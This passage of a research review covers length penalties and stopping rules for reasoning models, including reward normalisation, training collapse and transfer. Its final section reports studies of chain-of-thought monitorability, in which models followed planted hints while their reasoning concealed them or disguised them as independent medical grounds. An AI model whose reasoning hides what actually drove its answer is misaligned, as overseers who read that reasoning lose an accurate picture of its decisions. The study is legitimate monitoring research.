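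| Four answers to one question | Rewards | Average | Advantage of the longest right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right: 200, 200, 200 and 1,000 tokens | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| One right with 1,000 tokens, three wrong | 0.50, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 | +0.375 |
| One right with 2,500 tokens, three wrong | −0.25, 0, 0, 0 | −0.0625 | −0.1875 |

The contrast between the first two rows partly makes sense, because 1,000 tokens are wasteful on an easy question but produced the only right answer to the hard one. However, because that answer is the only right one, its length is also the average for right answers to its question. If training compared its length only with the lengths of right answers, it would lose nothing for length and its advantage would be 0.75, twice what it gets under the combined score.

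Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, call this fault the dilution of the length baseline. If p is the share of right answers, n the length of a right answer and L the average length of the right answers, its advantage is

(1 − p) − λ × (n − p × L)

The wrong answers effectively count as zero tokens long in the average, so training compares the lone 1,000-token answer with an average of 250 tokens. This dilution lowers the advantage of every right answer in the group by the same amount. It therefore weakens the incentive to be right but doesn't strengthen the preference for short answers over long ones.

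Peng and colleagues call the other fault a mismatch between difficulty and penalty. Hard questions tend to need long reasoning, so a fixed λ subtracts more from their rewards. In the last row of the table, the penalty exceeds the reward for a correct answer, so training discourages the only correct answer.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation would hide the dilution here but make the mismatch more abrupt. The only right answer's advantage would stay at +1.73 for any length below 2,000 tokens and switch to −1.73 above that.

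Peng and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), calculates the two parts separately:

1. It compares each answer's correctness with that of the other answers in the group.
2. It compares each right answer's length only with the lengths of the other right answers.
3. It multiplies the length part by the share of right answers, so length matters less on hard questions, and subtracts a fixed fraction of the result from the correctness part.

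They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,470 competition problems. The table gives average accuracy and tokens on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0%, 6,612 | 72.5%, 4,522 |
| Correctness only | 68.1%, 6,061 | 72.5%, 4,182 |
| Combined score, with GRPO | 64.6%, 4,747 | 68.3%, 2,981 |
| DDCA | **68.5%**, 4,908 | 72.2%, 3,095 |

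DDCA was about four points more accurate than the combined score at nearly the same length. Some of this gain may come from DDCA not dividing its advantages by the standard deviation.

Training on the combined score did the most harm on the easiest benchmark, a set of grade-school problems, where DeepScaleR's answers shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224 and its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. GRPO's normalisation can explain this because it creates the strongest pressure to shorten answers on easy questions, whereas the mismatch argument predicts too little pressure on them.

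Peng and colleagues also tested their remedy with each of its two parts removed. Without scaling by the share of correct answers, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, though that test has only 30 questions. Without the separate comparison of lengths, answers to MATH problems averaged 3,973 tokens instead of 3,248, at similar accuracy. The separate comparison therefore mainly saved tokens, while the scaling protected accuracy on hard questions. The designer still has to choose the weight on length, and heavier weights lowered accuracy on AIME.

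GDPO also normalises the correctness and length scores separately before adding them. Under GRPO, a pair of answers with total rewards of 0 and 2 gets the same advantages as a pair with 0 and 1, so meeting both aims counts no more than meeting one. GDPO makes the first pair's advantages twice as large as the second's. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which adopts GDPO, points out that adding the rewards first can also magnify noise. When one reward tends to rise as the other falls, they nearly cancel in the total, which is then divided by its small standard deviation.

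Separate normalisation still lets short wrong answers earn the length point, which may be why GDPO did best when only right answers could earn it. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation is not a reliable fix either. It worked for Arora and Zanette, but when Liu and colleagues tried it while training a small model to call software tools, the model produced the required output format 0% of the time, compared with 76% under GRPO and 81% under GDPO.

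A third option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole training batch, as Liu and colleagues did in their earlier work on DLER. A batch contains both right and wrong answers, so this division doesn't inflate a tiny difference in length. Accuracy on AIME began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around three points above GRPO at a similar length.

### A moving target

The best stopping point shifts during training. A step of thinking may not be worth the computation early in training, but may become worthwhile once the model has learned to use it well. Later, the model may be able to answer correctly without that step. Similarly, simulating further ahead can become worthwhile for a planner as its world model improves.

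At the start of training in DLER, all 16 answers to nearly half the training questions received no reward, mostly because they exceeded the length limit. Later, all 16 answers were correct for about 40% of the questions, and these answers were often very short. When training included all these questions, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens even though the limit was 4,000. When training skipped them, answers quickly became shorter, then grew longer again as the model began to solve harder questions.

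A fixed penalty can therefore seem to work at first and fail later. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this happening in a shopping app, where a language model predicts a customer's next search from earlier searches, clicks and purchases. The model writes a short rationale, then the predicted query. A quality score combines similarity to the customer's real query, support in the customer's behaviour, and an assessment by another language model. The team trained the same starting model with six different rewards.

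| Reward | Quality | Unusable queries | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 65.5% | 8.5% | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 62 |
| Plain length penalty | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0 |
| Penalty only on good queries, above a fixed budget | 74.0% | 3.0% | 42 |
| The same, with a budget for each input | 75.2% | 2.7% | 24 |
| The same, with λ adjusted during training | 75.7% | 2.6% | 20 |
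| The same, with the penalty multiplying quality | **78.6%** | 1.6% | 14 |

Early in training, the plain penalty seemed to work well. Quality reached 72.8% with a median of six reasoning tokens, almost matching the final result of training for quality alone. With more training, the model stopped writing rationales in all but 0.2% of cases, and quality fell below its starting level. Compared with training for quality alone, its queries scored higher for expression (0.81 against 0.76) but much lower for how well they fitted the customer's behaviour (0.39 against 0.76), so a check on fluency alone would have missed the collapse. Lee and colleagues' run with a uniform penalty also looked successful at first, with 86.8% accuracy at step 400 before it collapsed.

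A quality gate prevents much of this. In the shopping system, the gate compares reasoning lengths only when at least two queries for the same input are good enough. It sets the budget from the shorter good attempts, and reasoning that is shorter still earns no extra reward. With the gate, the model wrote a rationale 97% of the time. The final version also multiplies the quality score by a factor that shrinks as reasoning exceeds the budget. If this factor would rank a clearly worse query above a better one, training ignores length for that input.

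An inaccurate quality score limits how well a gate trained on it can perform. The team used the same automatic evaluator for training and for the final comparison, so part of the improvement may reflect that evaluator's biases.

A gated penalty can also discourage exploration too much. Deng and colleagues penalise an ARBITER attempt only if it earns at least 0.9, at least a quarter of the group shares the top reward, and the attempt is longer than three-quarters of those top-scoring attempts. Failures and rare successes therefore escape the penalty. They still switch the penalty on and off during training, because a comparison run with a continuous penalty found fewer bugs. In that run, the median attempt shortened from 17,200 tokens to 12,900, and the share of faulty programs the model broke fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. Alternating the penalty shortened attempts and avoided the late drop in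 reward seen without any length control.

Another approach is to introduce the pressure gradually. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) proposes rewarding longer reasoning at first, to help the model discover methods that work, and rewarding brevity once accuracy levels off. *ERR+* (2026) trains the structure of the reasoning before shortening it. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* leaves the length penalty off at first, then raises it to full strength. A gradual start protects a model that hasn't yet learned to think well, but it might not have prevented the shopping model's collapse, which came after promising early results.

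Like the methods in the previous section, Short-RL uses accuracy to control the penalty, switching it off when accuracy in a batch drops, according to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). When a method needs a reference accuracy, the right level is hard to choose. *Thinking Fast and Right* found in its experiments that a reference of 0.7 was too high. The penalty soon fell to zero and stayed there, so answers remained long. Larger adjustments to the penalty shortened answers faster but made it unstable, because accuracy in a single batch is noisy.

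Accuracy can also fall on the hardest problems while the average barely changes. ACOER kept overall accuracy on MATH-500 within half a percentage point of the original model's, but accuracy on the hardest of the benchmark's five difficulty levels fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

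## Do trained agents think longest where thinking helps most?

A model can learn to reason briefly without losing accuracy and still use its remaining tokens in the wrong places. An agent that has learned a real trade-off between computation and reward should pass three tests:

1. It beats the best fixed-budget baseline at the same average computation.
2. It thinks longer where more thinking changes the outcome, and not merely where problems are hard.
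3. It still does so on kinds of problem that it did not meet in training.

Results on the first test are mixed. Muppidi and colleagues' gate beat the best fixed budget in all five games, but Dong and colleagues' stopping rule saved barely more tokens than a fixed budget did. Many studies never run this test. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* that researchers typically compare a stopping method with full reasoning instead.

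### Why difficulty is a poor yardstick

Suppose an agent faces three problems. It solves the easy one with probability 0.98 however long it thinks. It solves the second with probability 0.40 after 2,000 tokens and 0.80 after 6,000. It can't solve the third at all. If it uses 1,000, 2,000 and 6,000 tokens on them, in that order, its thinking time rises with difficulty and it solves 1.38 problems on average. If it swaps the last two amounts, it uses the same 9,000 tokens and solves 1.78. The worse allocation has the higher correlation between difficulty and thinking time, because the hardest problem is one that more thinking can't solve.

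Such correlations are easy to find. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, token use rises roughly exponentially with difficulty in essentially every model. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares models' reasoning tokens with human response times on each question. After adjusting for question length, it finds a clear correlation for models including GPT-OSS-120B. Neither result shows whether the extra thinking improved the answers.

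Unanswerable questions come closer to the second test. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary number from 582 grade-school math problems, so the right response was to point out that it was missing. The table covers four models from 2024 and early 2025, all specially trained in reasoning except GPT-4o.

| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Pointed out the gap |
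|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The three reasoning models used two to four times as many tokens when the number was missing, and two of them noticed that it was missing less often than GPT-4o did. Reasoning models often noticed this early but kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant.

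### Measuring the benefit of length

In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much longer reasoning helps on each question. They sampled 64 answers per question from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and compared each answer's length with the average length of correct answers to the same question. On questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near that average or slightly below it, and fell when answers were much shorter or longer. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference to accuracy. Gemma-4 models and R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed a broadly similar but less consistent pattern.

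Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. If a model is right 10% of the time and we split its answers into a shorter and a longer half, their accuracy can differ by at most 20 percentage points. If it is right 50% of the time, the gap can reach 100 points. The model also set these lengths itself, and an answer may be long because the reasoning had already gone wrong, so cutting it short would not necessarily make it right.

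He and colleagues therefore also changed answer length through training. The short reward was correctness minus the answer's length as a fraction of the 6,144-token limit, and the long reward was correctness plus that fraction. The short reward improved accuracy on many questions that the models had solved between a quarter and half of the time, although a rule based on difficulty would have given these questions more tokens. The long reward raised accuracy on some of these questions and lowered it on others.

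As training continued under the short reward, the smallest model collapsed after about 35 steps. The 4-billion-parameter model's responses shrank, then grew again because its wrong responses became longer and more of them never reached a conclusion. The largest model's responses stayed short and accurate. Under the long reward, all three models' responses grew towards the length limit. The share of responses with a final answer fell to about 35% for the smallest model and 40% for the largest, while accuracy among finished responses hardly changed. The models also repeated themselves and rechecked their work more.

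The long reward probably encourages these effects, though He and colleagues call them unexpected. An answer that fills all 6,144 tokens without reaching a conclusion earns 1, while a correct answer of 1,000 tokens earns only 1.16.

Their alternative, CARE, sets the direction of the length reward separately for each question. It sorts 16 sampled answers by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. CARE applies the short reward if the shorter half is more accurate and the long reward if the longer half is. If the halves tie, it rewards correctness alone. The halves always tie when all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, so CARE avoids the pressure for brevity that GRPO's normalisation creates on those questions.

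The table shows accuracy and token counts averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. Xiang and colleagues' Adaptive Length Penalty penalizes each token less on hard questions.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1%, 11,586 | 52.7%, 11,078 | 52.9%, 11,200 |
| Correctness only | 41.2%, 9,049 | 54.8%, 7,767 | 58.6%, 8,371 |
| Adaptive Length Penalty | 42.3%, 9,862 | 54.9%, 7,389 | 58.8%, 8,292 |
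| CARE | **43.8%**, 8,154 | **57.4%**, 6,907 | **59.6%**, 7,707 |

CARE had the highest overall accuracy and the shortest answers at every size, though training for correctness alone shortened the 4-billion-parameter model's answers by about four-fifths as much. On the largest model, CARE scored 1.6 points below correctness-only training on AIME 2025. Some of the gains over the original models probably come from the test's limit of 16,384 tokens, since those models' answers averaged around 13,000 tokens on the competition problems.

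The signal behind CARE is noisy. If length made no difference and each answer were right with probability one half, the two halves would still differ in accuracy in about 80% of groups. CARE also puts no weight λ on computation. It rewards longer answers whenever the longer half did better, however small the gain, so it learns whether longer or shorter answers are more accurate but not whether the gain justifies the extra computation. A version that scaled the length reward by the size of the accuracy gap was slightly less accurate on average and used more tokens. He and colleagues did not compare CARE with a fixed budget.

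### How much reasoning comes after the answer

Another way to look for wasted thinking is to find the point where a model's answer stops changing. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B after every sentence of reasoning and made them answer. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions, solving numerical problems, writing search queries and choosing software tools.

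They estimate that about half of the reasoning tokens came after the last change of answer. The figures for individual models and tasks range from 16% to 65%, with a simple average of 42%. On three harder benchmarks, including AIME 2026, the share was between 32% and 67%. These shares seem to leave out questions on which the answer never changed. For example, Qwen3-4B kept its first answer on 98% of questions when choosing tools, so almost all of its reasoning made no difference, yet the reported share is 41%.

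Even so, these tokens are an upper limit on what a stopping rule could save without changing any answers. Suppose a model has reached a tentative answer in 100 traces, and further thinking will correct 20 of them. In hindsight, the remaining tokens were wasted in the other 80. But if nothing in the reasoning distinguishes the 80 from the 20, stopping all 100 at that point would lose 20 right answers, so the extra thinking may have been worthwhile even in the traces where it changed nothing.

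A real stopping rule therefore saves less. Qwen3-4B generated an average of 760 tokens after its answer last changed. Datta and colleagues trained a small probe on the model's hidden states to detect when the model could stop. Using it saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than two points. They compared the probe with stopping at random but not with a fixed budget, so this result does not settle the first test.

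Guan and colleagues measured accuracy instead of changes in the answer. They tested six open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming, and sampled 16 answers at each of many positions in a trace. On average, 64.3% of the tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and the final accuracy was nine points below that peak.

The nine-point loss is probably an overestimate, because the peak is the highest of many noisy measurements. If the true accuracy were 50% throughout a trace, the highest of 30 measurements would average about 75%, and continuing would seem to lose 25 points. This noise may help explain why the apparent loss was 17 points on difficult science questions but only two on MATH-500, where the models are usually right. *ThinkBrake* (2025) has a similar weakness. It estimates that perfect stopping would save Qwen3-4B-Thinking 54% of its tokens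 in mathematics and 89% in tool use, but its ideal rule can stop at any point where the model happens to give the right answer.

Another result from Guan and colleagues is directly relevant to the second test. When one model reasoned about the same question twice, the share of tokens after the peak differed by 20 percentage points on average. An estimate of the question's difficulty can't capture that variation, so a good stopping rule has to depend on the reasoning itself. In their comparison of ideal rules, choosing a stopping point for each trace did at least as well as choosing a token limit for each question, as it must, because a rule for each trace can stop wherever a token limit would. One published method of each kind did worse than the ideal rule of that kind.

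### Signals that models do not use

A model's own probabilities may contain some of the information that a stopping rule needs. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that extends several chains of thought at once, keeps those to which the model assigns the highest average log-probability per token, and accepts the first one that ends. On 100 MATH-500 problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right 92% of the time with 2,609 tokens using this search, compared with 84% and 3,419 tokens using ordinary sampling. These token counts exclude the chains that the search discarded.

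Accepting the first chain to finish favours short chains. But when Huang and colleagues kept chains based only on the probability of the latest token, answers were even shorter and accuracy fell to 79%. The probability of the whole chain therefore seems to indicate the quality of the reasoning. It is less clear whether it also indicates when to stop, because the search chooses among different chains, not among stopping points in a single chain.

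Brown and colleagues found that the probability of the stop token is a poor guide to when to stop in an untrained model. Huang and colleagues likewise observe that this probability can be low at the end of a good short chain, so ordinary sampling often continues past that point.

Models can learn to use this information. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues took two of every eight training answers from their search and sampled the other six normally, with no length penalty. Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 66.6% on AIME 2025 with 10,052 tokens. With ordinary GRPO, it reached the same accuracy with 13,981 tokens, and the original model scored 67.3% with 18,342.

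Damage to a model can also lengthen its reasoning without any benefit. Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) found that mild quantisation did little harm to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, but with one 3-bit method, the model's answers to MATH-500 problems grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens while accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%. Larger models were less affected.

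The quantised model reached the right answer and then abandoned it in 139 of its 265 errors, compared with 19 of the original model's 72. Such failures account for about 60% of the errors added by quantisation, and the rest are mostly faulty logic or arithmetic. Quantisation changed the model's predictions most at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to open a new line of reasoning, and least at mathematical symbols. Making 50 such words less likely shortened reasoning by 12–23% on average across five models, usually without lowering accuracy.

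### Giving up too soon and thinking too long

Some models abandon ideas too quickly. *SmartSwitch* (2025) counts how often R1-Distill-Qwen models drop a line of reasoning within 100 tokens. They do this more often on harder MATH-500 problems and in wrong answers. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues found that wrong answers contained 225% more tokens and 418% more changes of approach than right ones. A model can therefore think too little about each idea and too long overall, and a penalty on total length would not make it explore each idea further. But hard problems may cause both the switching and the errors, so these counts do not prove that switching lowers accuracy.

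A budget can also cut off useful thinking. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tests 14 models on factual questions. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose by more than six points for two Gemini 2.5 models when their budget increased from 256 to 1,024 tokens.

Most of the other results in that study show little or no benefit from longer thinking, which can't supply a fact that the model never learned. The reasoning of o4-mini grew more than eightfold at higher effort settings, but its accuracy barely changed. On one benchmark, GPT-5 gained three to five points between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort, although its reasoning more than doubled. GPT-5 mini gave more false answers when it thought longer.

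Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) finds this on tasks designed to provoke it, but not on standard arithmetic benchmarks. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tests reasoning about what other people believe. Higher reasoning effort made no significant difference on two simpler benchmarks, and long reasoning hurt performance on a highly complex one. Giving the most tokens to the most complex questions would have made performance worse on these tests.

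### New kinds of problem

Several studies trained models on mathematics alone to answer briefly, then tested them on other subjects. In *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), whose models include Qwen3-32B, answers became shorter on science, common-sense, programming and long-document tasks, with minimal loss of accuracy. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports similar reductions in length for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on general and open-ended questions. In *SmartThinker* (2026), models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters gave shorter and more accurate answers on general knowledge and programming tests.

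Shorter answers in a new subject are not enough to pass the third test, because a model that had only learned to skip its final checks would also give shorter answers. *Taming the Thinker* (2026) hints at something more selective. After training on mathematics, its model's answers stayed about the same length on two common-sense and science benchmarks and grew slightly longer on a third, while accuracy rose on all three. But averages for whole benchmarks can't show whether the extra tokens went to the questions that needed them.

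Accuracy may also fall more outside the training subject. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models on competition mathematics. One method cut answers off at a token limit, and another used Kimi k1.5's relative length penalty. The table shows accuracy and reasoning tokens on MATH-500 and on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge.

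| Model | Training | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 89%, 5,497 | 87%, 2,221 |
| Qwen3-4B | Cut-off | 93%, 1,061 | 86%, 671 |
| Qwen3-4B | Relative length | 90%, 893 | 85%, 490 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 92%, 4,406 | 89%, 1,595 |
| Qwen3-8B | Cut-off | 91%, 1,781 | 86%, 588 |
| Qwen3-8B | Relative length | 91%, 855 | 87%, 382 |
| Olmo3-7B | None | 92%, 5,050 | 81%, 3,162 |
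| Olmo3-7B | Cut-off | 93%, 3,410 | 80%, 1,763 |
| Olmo3-7B | Relative length | 90%, 1,467 | 77%, 590 |

The agents' brevity carried over to general knowledge in all six cases. Their accuracy in mathematics rose in three cases and fell in three, but their accuracy on MMLU-Redux fell in all six, by about two points on average.

### Whether brevity hides how a model reached its answer

People also read a model's reasoning to find out why it gave an answer, and a length penalty might remove the informative parts. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured this in two ways.

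First, they asked other language models to predict a trained model's decision in one case from its decision in a similar case, with and without its reasoning. The cases included medical diagnoses and bank customers. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning provides:

(accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the original Olmo3-7B, predictions were right 64.2% of the time without the reasoning and 77.9% with it, which gives a score of 38%. After training with the L1 method, which teaches a model to follow requested lengths, the score was about 21%. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of three models and five ways of controlling length.

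The main reason was that the trained models decided less consistently, which makes them harder to predict regardless of the reasoning they write. The original Olmo3-7B based its diabetes diagnoses almost entirely on blood glucose. After L1 training, it still named glucose as the main risk factor in its reasoning, but its answers no longer reliably followed glucose levels. Shorter reasoning was not always less informative. With the relative penalty, Qwen3-8B's reasoning became 65% shorter and its score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

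The second measurement tested whether a reader could detect an improper influence. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a hint to a question, such as the user's political views or a remark that most doctors favour a certain wrong diagnosis. Another language model read only the reasoning and judged whether the hint had affected the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, detection of the user's influence never fell by more than 0.08, even when reasoning was up to 70% shorter. Detection of the medical hints usually fell by 0.1 or less, but it fell by more than 0.2 in all three models when they had to reason in about 512 tokens. With that limit, Qwen3-8B's reasoning ignored the hint in 40% of the answers that followed it, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the hint but presented it as support for a conclusion reached on medical grounds.

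The 512-token setting also lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 89% to 69%, so brevity alone may not explain the loss of openness. The experiments covered only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and none of the tasks required a long series of actions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tried a test in which agents pursue hidden goals during such tasks, but even 32-billion-parameter models could not complete the tasks reliably enough to provide a measurement.
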